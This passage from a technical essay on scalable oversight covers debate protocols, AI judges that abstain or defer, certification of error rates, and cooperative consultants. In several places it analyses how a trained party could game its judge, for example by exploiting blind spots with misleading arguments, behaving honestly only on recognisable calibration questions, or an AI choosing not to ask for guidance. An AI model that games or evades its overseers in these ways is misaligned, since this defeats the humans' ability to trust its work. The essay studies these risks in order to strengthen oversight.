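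Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, asked why the result shouldn't change people's views, since it shows that obfuscation threatens only completeness. Barnes answered that she had always seen it that way. A judge can achieve soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and the hard part is accepting the honest arguments that look the same. In her view, the new protocol doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 report.

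Barnes is right about those examples, but prover-estimator debate does improve on having the judge ignore suspicious arguments. To ignore them, the judge has to recognise them, which an outmatched judge often can't do. In prover-estimator debate, the judge only has to settle one small claim at the end, and stable arguments succeed even when they are long.

Barnes sees two ways the problem might still be manageable. Obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, perhaps because debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for what they know. She thinks the honest debaters in her own experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Failing that, a new protocol would have to detect whether the debaters could find a flaw if one existed. For example, mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a proposed proof step is correct, but nobody can quickly tell which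 range of numbers contains a factor of RSA-2048.

Pfau suggests testing how common stable arguments are by asking debaters whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters have seen the textbook's proof, but the judge has not. A dishonest debater could offer a different correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof a textbook author would find natural. Pfau admits it is unclear what independent evidence would look like here.

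## Setting the confidence level below which a judge refuses

In prover-estimator debate, the judge doesn't have to recognise the arguments it can't follow. A judge that may refuse has to recognise them in every case, and somebody has to decide how much doubt justifies a refusal. If the judge refuses at the slightest doubt, it will give hardly any verdicts, but if it refuses only when it is completely lost, many of its verdicts will be wrong.

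### Weighing a refusal against an error

The standard rule comes from Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, a paper about pattern-recognition systems. Suppose a correct verdict costs nothing, a wrong one costs *W* and a refusal costs *R*. A judge that is right with probability *p* can expect to lose (1 − *p*)*W* by giving a verdict, so it should refuse when

1 − *p* > *R*/*W*.

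If refusing to decide on a code change costs the company 5, because an engineer has to look at it, and a wrong verdict costs 100, the judge should refuse whenever its chance of error is above 5/100. It therefore needs to be 95% sure to give a verdict. If a refusal costs 20, the judge only needs to be 80% sure. Once a refusal costs 50 or more, the judge has no reason to refuse, because with two possible verdicts it is always at least 50% sure of the more likely one.

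How much harm a refusal does depends on what happens by default. The harm can be enormous, as with the self-driving car heading for a wall, and it can vary from case to case. The version of Chow's rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for this variation, so a company could require less certainty from the judge on an urgent security fix than on a change that can wait.

Wrong approvals usually do more damage than wrong rejections. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives a general form of the rule, in which the judge calculates the expected loss from each verdict and refuses if every verdict has a higher expected loss than refusing. Suppose the loss is 100 for approving unsafe code, 10 for rejecting safe code and 5 for refusing. The judge should approve if it is more than 95% sure that the code is safe, reject if it thinks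 this is less than 50% likely, and refuse in between. A judge that thinks the code has a 40% chance of being safe should therefore reject it, even though it is far from sure that the code is unsafe.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the share of refusals changes with the cut-off. If lowering the cut-off from 95% to 94% adds 100 verdicts, five or six of them should be wrong. This calculation would suit an outmatched judge because it needs no known answers, but like the rule itself, it assumes that the judge's probabilities are right.

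### Whether AI judges know when to refuse

The simplest way to apply the rule is to state the cut-off in the judge's instructions. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on general-knowledge questions with 12 versions of four small open models. The instructions used a scoring rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues, under which a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns *t*. This is Chow's rule with *R*/*W* = 1 − *t*, so a model should answer only if its confidence is above *t*.

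The cut-off *t* had almost no effect on how often the models abstained. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the abstention rate at *t* = 0.75 rose from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points as *t* went from 0.5 to 0.9, though it should have risen. A judge that refuses often may therefore not be following its cut-off. Larger models do somewhat better. According to Moon, the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as *t* rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored worse than if they had abstained on every question.

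Other tests check whether models notice that a question has no definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Across 20 models, size made almost no difference to abstention. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning but gave a definite answer anyway. A prompt describing when to abstain helped, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying problem. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old.

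*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as agents in simulated software environments. Each of the 263 tasks had two versions, one that the agent should carry out and one with a single change that means it should refuse or ask for clarification. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the first kind correctly and 59.1% of the second. The best model got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs, and success on one version hardly predicted success on the other. Models did worst on pairs in which sources contradicted each other, where they averaged 28%. This is a bad sign for debate, because the judge hears contradictory claims in every case.

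Neither benchmark involves judging a debate. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) comes slightly closer. Models had to compare options without enough information to settle the comparison, and they tended to fill the gap with an assumption, for instance by completing a partial ranking in alphabetical order. Offering "uncertain" as an answer stopped this in some settings but not others.

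*Jagged Judges* (2026) found that when a counter-argument changed an AI judge's verdict, the new verdict was far more often wrong than right. It proposes measuring a judge's confidence by whether its verdict stays the same after rewording, a single challenge and sustained pressure. This takes more compute than asking the judge how sure it is, but a verdict that changes under challenge seems a good candidate for refusal.

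### Certifying a cut-off on known cases

Since judges apply a cut-off so poorly themselves, the developer can have a separate program apply it. The judge gives a verdict and a confidence score on every case, and the program discards the verdicts that score too low. Franc and colleagues show that the score only has to rank the cases correctly by their risk of error, so it doesn't have to be an accurate probability.

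To choose the cut-off, the developer needs calibration cases, which are disputes with known answers. Suppose that the judge hears *N* of them, that *m* verdicts score above the cut-off, and that *w* of these are wrong. Then

coverage = *m*/*N*, and error among accepted verdicts = *w*/*m*.

The second figure may be low by luck, especially if *m* is small. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound allows for this. It is the error rate *U* at which the judge would still have a 5% chance of making *w* or fewer errors:

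Σ C(*m*, *i*) *U*^*i* (1 − *U*)^(*m*−*i*) = 0.05, summed from *i* = 0 to *w*,

where C(*m*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* verdicts out of *m*. If the true error rate is above *U*, a result this good has less than a 5% chance of occurring.

With no errors, the formula reduces to (1 − *U*)^*m* = 0.05. A judge that errs 5% of the time has a 5.1% chance of getting 58 verdicts in a row right and a 4.8% chance of getting 59. So if all 59 accepted verdicts are right, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. If one verdict is wrong, the developer needs 93 accepted verdicts to support the same claim, and if two are wrong, 124. Showing an error rate below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 accepted verdicts with no errors.

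The 95% here is the developer's confidence in a claim about many verdicts, whereas Chow's rule uses the judge's confidence in a single verdict. A certified error rate of 5% is also a weaker condition than Chow's, because it is an average. Suppose the judge accepts 80 cases with a 1% chance of error each and 20 cases with a 21% chance each, for an average of 5%. If the penalty is 5 for refusing a case and 100 for an error, each of those 20 verdicts has an expected penalty of 21, and the judge would have done better to refuse them.

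Franc and colleagues prove that three aims lead to the same kind of rule, a cut-off on the risk of error: minimising the total cost, deciding as many cases as possible at a given error rate, and making as few errors as possible at a given coverage. But the cut-offs can differ. A developer that knows its costs should also check the error rate among the verdicts that only just pass the cut-off, which takes more cases with known answers.

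### Searching for evidence before refusing

A judge that is unsure may only lack a fact. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, therefore use two thresholds with a web search between them. An AI judge decides whether another model's answer to a factual question is correct, without seeing a reference answer:

1. The judge gives a verdict from its own knowledge. If its uncertainty is below the first threshold, the verdict stands.
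2. Otherwise, the system searches the web for the question and shows the judge the top three results.
3. The judge decides again. If its uncertainty is now below the second threshold, the new verdict stands.
4. If not, the judge refuses.

The uncertainty score comes from the probabilities that the judge assigns to "True" and "False". Badshah and colleagues tried four small judges: Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The judges assessed answers from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B to 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. In each of 100 runs, the researchers used a random half of the questions for calibration and the other half for testing.

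The average error among accepted verdicts stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset. The results below are for Qwen3-8B judging answers from another copy of itself, with a target of 20%. The last column corrects for the number of thresholds tried.

| Dataset | Coverage without search | Coverage with search | Error with search | Coverage with search and correction |
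| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 16% | 93% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 12% | 100% |
| NQ-Open | 7% | 82% | 18% | 5% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 18% | 30% |

Searching greatly increased coverage because of the evidence it provided. When the judge reconsidered its verdict without that evidence, coverage on HotpotQA rose only from 5% to 7%. These questions have published answers, so for disputes that no published text settles, the coverage without search is probably the better guide.

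An error rate of 20% is also high for a judge whose verdicts matter. With a target error rate of 5%, no judge had coverage above 21% on any dataset, and the highest coverage on NQ-Open and HotpotQA was 2%.

A developer who tries many thresholds will probably find one that looks good by luck, so the test must correct for the number tried. Suppose 20 thresholds all have a true error rate just above the target, and each has a 5% chance of passing anyway. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be 64%. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% by the number of attempts. With 1,000 calibration questions there can be a million pairs of thresholds, so each pair has to pass at a significance level of 0.05/1,000,000. Supporting an error rate below 5% would then take 328 accepted verdicts without an error, compared with 59 without the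 correction.

Badshah and colleagues use the uncorrected thresholds for their main results. They argue that the correction is far too strict, because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same cases, and that the errors stayed within the target anyway. Both points are fair, but the formal guarantee doesn't cover thresholds chosen this way. A developer could avoid most of the loss by choosing the thresholds on one part of the calibration set and certifying them on the rest, since only one pair would then need to be tested on the second part.

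The certificate also depends on the known answers being right. In this experiment, a language model decided whether each answer matched the reference. When the researchers required an exact match instead, the 14-billion-parameter judge's coverage on NQ-Open, with a target of 15%, fell from 56% to zero. Exact matching is too strict because it marks correct answers as wrong if they are worded differently. Correctness may be even harder to define in a dispute over code.

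### Certifying agreement with people

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives an earlier guarantee of this kind, on how often a judge comparing two responses agrees with the majority of human raters. Cheap models judge first, and cases where their confidence is too low go to stronger models. If the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the system refuses.

The models' own confidence was again unreliable. When Jung and colleagues accepted GPT-4's verdicts whenever its confidence was above 85%, those verdicts reached 85% agreement in only one of 1,000 runs. To get a better confidence score, they had the model simulate several people, usually five, by showing it examples of different people's preferences and having it predict each person's choice. Confidence was low when the predictions conflicted. For GPT-4 judging chat responses, this method cut the average gap between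 confidence and agreement from about 22 points to less than 10.

They also found a way to try many cut-offs without dividing the permitted error among them. They start with the strictest cut-off, lower it step by step, and stop as soon as the upper bound exceeds the target. A bad cut-off can be certified only if the strictest bad one passes its test by luck. Because this depends on a single test, the chance of a false certificate stays at the level the developer chose.

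On conversations from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it had to decide every case. With a target of 85% agreement, Jung's system decided 63% of cases and met the target in 91% of runs, in line with the 90% it was designed for. People also disagreed more with one another about the cases it refused than about those it decided.

Agreement with people is the right standard for questions of taste, but it is much less useful for deciding whether code is safe. If most raters accept a polished but false argument, a judge that also accepts it counts as correct. The certificate therefore can't reveal errors that the judge shares with its human raters.

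### When the parties adapt to the judge

Both guarantees require new cases to resemble the calibration cases, but some changes do little harm. Jung and colleagues calibrated their system on responses from one group of chatbots and tested it on responses from another. It still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, although coverage at the 85% target fell to 55%. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches about three months later, many of the results had changed, but the error rate stayed below the target.

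Other changes do more harm. Moon calibrated a threshold on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, another set of short factual questions. At *t* = 0.75, the threshold did worse than telling the models they could abstain. Nobody in these tests was trying to mislead the judge. The chatbots in Jung's experiment, for example, had not been trained against the judge.

Parties trained to win can make a judge's rare errors common. Suppose that 1% of the calibration cases a judge accepts contain one kind of misleading argument, and the judge is wrong about 90% of these and 1% of the others. Its overall error rate is 1.9%, and with enough cases the developer can certify that it is below 5%. If the solver then learns to use this kind of argument in 30% of accepted cases, the error rate rises to 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 90%, or 27.7%. Coverage may not fall, because the judge is confident about these cases, so the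 developer may get no warning.

According to Badshah and colleagues, any change to the task, the answering model or the judge requires a new calibration. The answering model changes constantly during training. The developer could put the same calibration questions to the judge again with new arguments, as long as the parties never train on those questions. This takes computing time but requires no new answers. It would catch the solver in the example if the solver also used its misleading argument on the calibration questions. A capable party might recognise those questions, perhaps because they resemble textbook problems, and argue more honestly on them.

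A judge is also hardest to calibrate on the disputes it can't follow, because often nobody knows the answers to them. A developer could get cases with known answers by planting faults in programs or collecting old disputes that later events settled. But these cases may be easier than the new disputes, or differ from them in ways that affect the judge's errors.

A weak judge also needs more cases. If its confidence is high enough in only one case out of ten, the developer needs about 590 known answers to obtain 59 accepted verdicts, all of which must be right. In Badshah's experiment, three of the four judges had much lower coverage on the three harder datasets when they assessed the larger model's answers. On HotpotQA with a 20% target, the best coverage fell from 86% to 53%. If a judge is so outmatched that its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, no cut-off will make its accepted verdicts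 more accurate, and it can meet a strict target only by refusing every case.

High-stakes uses require even more testing. To support a claim that its error rate is below one in 10,000, the judge would have to give about 30,000 accepted verdicts without a mistake. Few developers will have that many difficult disputes with known answers.

A failed calibration is more informative than a successful one. If no cut-off passes on the hardest questions that experts can still settle, the judge is unlikely to be reliable on harder questions, and the developer can stop using its verdicts on them. A judge with a cut-off that passes may still fail on questions only slightly harder than those tested.

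## Deferring: passing the case to another overseer

A judge that fails calibration on hard questions can still send those questions to another overseer. A deferral normally ends in a verdict, so the default doesn't apply as it does after a refusal. Whether that verdict is any better depends on the next overseer's accuracy on the cases it receives, which may differ a lot from its overall accuracy.

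### When passing a case on improves the verdict

Researchers call this problem learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, study a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) that can either decide a case or leave it to an expert. If all errors are equally bad and asking is free, the classifier should defer on case *x* whenever

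P(expert is right | *x*) ≥ P(classifier is right | *x*).

Both probabilities are for the case at hand. If asking costs *c* and a wrong verdict costs *W*, the expert's advantage must exceed *c*/*W*. When an engineer's time costs 5 and a wrong verdict costs 100, the judge should defer only if the engineer's probability of being right is more than five percentage points higher than the judge's. Chow's rule for refusals is the special case in which the expert is never wrong.

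Suppose a judge hears 100 disputes about code, of which 70 are clear and 30 turn on timing. It feels unsure about the timing disputes and wants to pass them on. These are the (invented) accuracies of the judge and two engineers:

| Overseer | 70 clear disputes | 30 timing disputes | All 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge | 90% | 60% | 81% |
| General engineer | 98% | 55% | 85% |
| Timing specialist | 70% | 80% | 73% |

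Passing the timing disputes to the general engineer, who has the best overall record, lowers the system's accuracy from 81% to 79.5%, whereas passing them to the specialist, who has the worst, raises it to 87%. The general engineer would be useful on the clear disputes, but the judge is confident enough to decide those without help.

To apply the rule, a developer needs a record of the expert's verdicts on cases with known answers. In one experiment, Mozannar and Sontag used 5,000 small pictures labelled by crowdworkers, and simulated an expert by picking one worker's label at random. This expert was right 95.2% of the time overall, but 97.8% on horses and 91% on cats. The classifier learned to decide about half of the pictures itself, with 99.2% accuracy, and the combined system was right 96.3% of the time. These figures imply that the expert was right on only about 93% of the pictures passed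 to it, below its overall average, which illustrates that cases hard for one overseer are often hard for the next.

Combining two overseers can also make a bias worse. In a test on tweets, a classifier's rate of wrongly flagging harmless tweets was 22.6 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for others. A simulated expert's gap was 3 points. When each tweet went to whichever of the two was more confident, the gap grew to 44.9 points, so testing the two overseers separately isn't enough.

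### A stronger AI

A company would probably send hard cases to a larger model, which is quick and usually more accurate. That only helps if the larger model is right where the first judge is wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how far two models' mistakes overlap. For yes-or-no verdicts, their measure comes down to

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

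where chance agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their errors were independent.

Two judges that are each right 90% of the time would agree by chance on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If they agree on 94%, κ is 0.12/0.18, or 0.67. Both are then wrong on 7% of questions, so the second judge repeats 70% of the first judge's errors, compared with 10% if their errors were independent.

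Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that models' errors are more correlated when the models are more accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. Choosing a model from another developer should therefore help, though probably less as models improve.

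This matters for oversight because the party under review is a strong model, and an overseer close to its level is more likely to share the misunderstanding behind a false argument. When Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark other models' answers without a reference solution, the judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). These models are old, and the study doesn't establish that similarity causes the favouritism.

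A test with newer models had a similar result. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) started with two cheap judges that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. They calculated what would happen if these judges passed uncertain cases to a language model such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, using 5,003 items, from chemistry answers to essays, that people had also judged. Even when they used the human labels to choose the cut-offs, deferral beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. With more expensive models as the second judge, the largest gain was 1.7 points.

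The reason seems to be that the language models share the cheap judges' errors. When one of the cheap judges was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Some of these "errors" may only reflect rating conventions that nobody had told the judges about, since most of the AI judges tended to rate work lower than people did. Deferral still saved money, because the language models cost at least 16 times as much as the cheap judges. That is a good reason for a company to use it, but catching the first judge's confident errors requires a different kind of overseer.

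### People and AI models judging the same debates

A human overseer is slower and more expensive, but may be less likely to share an AI's mistakes. In an experiment by Carro and colleagues, laypeople and AI models judged the same debates, so their judgments can be compared.

For each of the ten topics, the researchers wrote ten pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement. Two copies of the debating model defended the rival statements for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The researchers collected 507 human judgments across debate, consultancy and group conditions. In each condition, about half the people began with a false general belief about the topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft never existed. Eight AI models also served as judges. The table shows results for people and six of the models when the researchers had not planted any beliefs.

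| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. Debate improved people's accuracy more than that of most of the models, but all five commercial models were still far more accurate than people after the debate. These models probably knew many of the facts from their training data. For these questions, a developer would do better to defer to GPT-5.2 than to a layperson.

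To put the models in the same position as the people, the researchers also instructed them to hold a true or false general belief. Accuracy then started near 50%. Debate raised it to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but left Claude Sonnet 4 at 50.8%, slightly below where it had started. The models had to answer from the assigned perspective but also revise it if the debate gave them good reason. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the results may partly show how each model handled these conflicting instructions.

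They also caution that the commercial judges were not much weaker than the debaters, which may partly explain the mixed results. No outside experts checked the statements. The results are also limited as evidence about deferral because the human judges were laypeople, and a company would want to send its hard cases to an expert.

### Panels

Several overseers are better than one to the extent that their errors differ. If the average correlation between the errors of *n* judges is ρ, a standard approximation is that together they are worth

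*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which makes the ten worth about 3.5. At that correlation, no panel is worth as many as five independent judges, however large it is. Ten copies of one small model, with the correlation of 0.94 reported earlier for such juries, are worth barely more than one.

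A panel's accuracy also depends on how it reaches its verdict. In the study by Carro and colleagues, groups of people who voted after a debate were right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before it. Weighting votes by confidence raised this to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the case after the debate did not improve accuracy further. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44% after discussion.

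The copies tended to conform to the majority whether or not it was right. When no consensus was required, a copy that disagreed with all the others gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong answer 17.7% of the time. Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, which improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers call their panel results preliminary, partly because the judges on the mixed panels were also assigned different personas, so the benefit may not come from mixing models. For now, independent votes look safer for people and for copies of one model.

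### The party under review

The AI whose work is under review could well be the most accurate overseer on a set of test cases, since it is more capable than its judge, which is what makes oversight hard. A developer who applied the learning-to-defer rule mechanically might therefore send the case back to that AI and let it decide on its own work. The coder has already said that its change is safe, so letting it decide means approving every change that the judge can't follow. Letting the critic decide instead would block all of those changes.

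Good results on test cases don't remove the problem, because the party has a stake in the real cases and learns from their outcomes. In the earlier example of a solver with an obfuscated argument, the judge accepted the argument 28% of the time and was lost 60% of the time. If the solver decides in its own favor whenever the judge is lost, it earns an average reward of 0.28 + 0.60 = 0.88 with the argument, compared with 0.50 for the simple wrong answer. When the judge refused to decide those cases and each earned a reward of 0.5, the solver's average was 0.58.

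Any recipient creates a weaker form of the same incentive. A party gains by confusing the first judge whenever it is more likely to win before the next one. A fresh copy of the party is therefore a poor choice of recipient, even if it has no memory of the case, because it probably finds the same arguments convincing.

### Using the party's knowledge without giving it the decision

A judge can ask the party to explain its work and still make the final decision. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when a person with limited time can safely accept an AI's claim after this kind of questioning. In their main example, an AI proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser picks a requirement at random (for example, that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap), asks the AI for the relevant entries and checks them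 against the original records.

Each round can go wrong in two ways. Even a correctly executed check may pass a false claim, with probability at most *q*. The person may also carry out the check wrongly, with probability at most 1 − *c*. In the worst case a botched check always passes, so a false claim survives the round with probability at most

*b* = (1 − *c*) + *cq*.

The organiser keeps a score that starts at 1 and divides it by *b* after every passed check. The organiser accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerable chance of accepting a false claim, and rejects it if a check fails or time runs out first. Zhang and colleagues prove that this procedure accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, however the AI adapts its answers.

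A true claim must also pass every round. If the AI gives an adequate answer with probability at least *a* each time, and the organiser has time for the *n* checks needed to reach the threshold, a true claim is accepted with probability at least (*ac*)^*n*. More checks therefore protect against false claims but cause more true ones to fail.

The method works well when each check is easy and likely to expose an error. For example, a randomised check can test whether an AI has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly. It catches a wrong product at least half the time and takes much less arithmetic than redoing the multiplication. In an illustration that assumes the AI's answers and the person's checks are each about 99% reliable, five checks limit false acceptance to 3.3%, and the person accepts a correct product at least 91% of the time. Redoing the whole multiplication by hand, with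 an assumed 93.8% chance of getting it right, only limits false acceptance to 6.2%.

Random checking works badly when errors are rare and scattered. If a schedule has 100 requirements and only one fails, a random check selects that one 1% of the time. With a 90% chance of executing each check correctly, the organiser would need 332 passes in a row to reach δ = 5%. The organiser would almost certainly make mistakes over that many checks, so there is no useful guarantee that a correct schedule would be accepted.

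The dispute over timing is harder still, because nobody has a complete list of the ways two parts of a program could interfere. Zhang and colleagues say their guarantees may not extend to claims about how a program behaves on every input. Somebody also has to justify the two error bounds. The bound on human mistakes must hold even if the AI gives accurate answers in a confusing form, so measuring people's average success rate isn't enough.

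Nobody has yet tested the method on people. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which a second AI questions the first, but the questioning AI didn't use the prescribed checks or the scoring rule. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct initial answers and 15% of its wrong ones, counting only answers that Sonnet never changed. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Haiku could still ask questions on that exam, but its acceptance was no longer evidence that an answer was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on the same exam when it questioned GPT-5.5, accepting 73% of correct answers and 37% of wrong ones.

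### Letting the AI decide when to ask

The AI under review can also start a deferral. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a game. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act on its own ("play") or ask for guidance, while a human simultaneously chooses whether to trust the AI or oversee it. The human can change or stop the action only if the AI asks and the human oversees. The human cannot override an AI that plays, because the model is meant for settings where forcing an intervention would be impractical or impossible.

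Their main guarantee is that if the AI gains by playing instead of asking, the human doesn't lose. It rests on two conditions. The first is that the game has a shared potential Φ, so that the long-run values of the AI and the human are

*V*(AI) = Φ + *U*(AI) and *V*(human) = Φ + *U*(human),

where neither side's own choices affect its own *U*. If the AI gains by playing, Φ must have risen, which benefits the human too. The second condition, the ask-burden assumption, is that *U*(human) doesn't fall when the AI asks less often. Together they rule out a loss for the human.

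A designer can meet both conditions by giving the two sides the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. In one experiment, the penalties were 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. Considering only a single step, asking and overseeing are then worthwhile if together they have more than a 0.4% chance (0.2/50) of preventing an unsafe action.

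The conditions largely assume that the AI's interests move with the human's, which is what an overseer would like to find out. Overman and Bayati relax them by letting each side also have private rewards of up to κ per step. A switch from asking to playing that benefits the AI can then leave the human worse off by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 40, nearly as much as the penalty for an unsafe action, so a small private incentive can make the guarantee almost useless. The model addresses accidental loss of control, and an AI that intended harm could choose not to ask.

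In their most realistic test, Overman and Bayati trained two language models, one to play the AI and one to play the human, on simulated tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The AI learned to ask at 99.4% of the risky decision points and 3.9% of the safe ones. This is good evidence that a model can learn when to ask, but the simulation guaranteed a safe result whenever the AI asked and the "human" oversaw.

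A simpler test used a weaker overseer on a grid with patches of lava. The overseer didn't know the way to the goal and only chose random moves that avoided the lava, but it and the AI still learned to reach the goal safely. An overseer can therefore be much weaker than the AI at the task, provided it can recognise danger. In the timing dispute, the judge can't tell whether the code is dangerous, so asking it would help little.

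## Switching to a different procedure

A judge with no better overseer to defer to may still reach a sound verdict by switching to a different procedure. Besides dismissing the critic or requiring load tests, the judge in the timing dispute could add a second critic, or have the two AIs work out together where they disagree instead of competing. It could also narrow the question from "is this change safe?" to "can these two functions write to the same record at once?"

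The experiments on these options mostly compare procedures that researchers chose before the case began. They help show which procedure suits which judge, but provide less evidence about what happens when a judge switches procedures partway through a case.

### From competing to cooperating

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replaced debate with a procedure modelled on mediation. Two AI consultants answer a question independently, and the procedure begins if their answers differ:

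1. Each consultant reads the other's argument and names the crux, which is the premise or step that the disagreement turns on.
2. Each reconsiders how likely the two answers are to be right.
3. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument.
4. If they now agree, the discussion ends. Otherwise they repeat these steps, for at most five turns.
5. The judge reads the exchange and answers the question.

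In the debates used for comparison, both consultants had to defend their first answers to the end.

The test used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which one consultant was right and the other wrong. One pair of consultants was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, got about 20% of the questions right without help. They were right 62.1% of the time after a cooperative discussion, 49.2% after a debate, and 57.0% when each consultant argued separately without seeing the other's case.

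Tossing a coin between the two answers would have been right half the time, so these judges got nothing from the debates beyond a shortlist. Cooperation did better, but always siding with the stronger consultant would have been right 64.6% of the time. (A judge may not know which consultant is stronger, of course.)

The judge also has very little to do in this procedure. The consultants ended in agreement in about 98% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 cases out of 607. A simplified version of a result that Jiang and colleagues prove shows when that is an advantage. Let *d* be the share of cases in which the consultants still disagree at the end, *a* the share of agreed answers that are right, and *q* the judge's accuracy when it must choose between rival answers. If the judge accepts every agreed answer, its accuracy is

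(1 − *d*)*a* + *dq*,

compared with *q* in a debate. Cooperation therefore gives better verdicts when *a* is greater than *q*, meaning that the consultants' agreements are more reliable than the judge. (This assumes that the disputes they fail to resolve are no harder to judge than the rest.) If *d* is 2%, raising *q* from 50% to 90% adds less than one point to the judge's accuracy under cooperation, and 40 points in a debate.

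The results for judges of different strength fit this pattern. Cooperation beat debate by an average of 6.3 percentage points for the weakest judges, but lost to it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. This comparison uses only one pair of consultants, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, because the judges hardly differed in ability on the other pair's questions. All of these models are now old, so the judge strength at which debate overtakes cooperation could be quite different today.

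A bigger worry is that the consultants may agree on the wrong answer, and their confidence is little help in detecting this. Judging by the paper's calibration scores, a consultant that switched to a wrong answer or kept one reported high confidence more than half the time.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants follow instructions and reason reliably, and they say that debate and cooperation are similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model. But cooperation looks more vulnerable to uncritical agreement, because two consultants can settle on whatever answer the judge will accept, while a debater is rewarded for exposing the other side's errors. The experiment involved no training, so it can't show whether consultants would learn to agree in this way.

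### When a critic is worth adding

Elasky and colleagues (2026) give the most specific advice on when to bring in a critic. In their study, debate helped three of five pairs of models. The programming task had 976 competition problems with hidden tests. The logic task used the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, so it lacked ability rather than information.

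The score was macro-F1. In the notation used earlier for correct and incorrect verdicts, it equals

*TP*/(2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*) + *TN*/(2*TN* + *FP* + *FN*),

which is 1 for a perfect judge. The last two columns below give the share of the judge's correct verdicts that it had backed with checks of its own.

| Debating model and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
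| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
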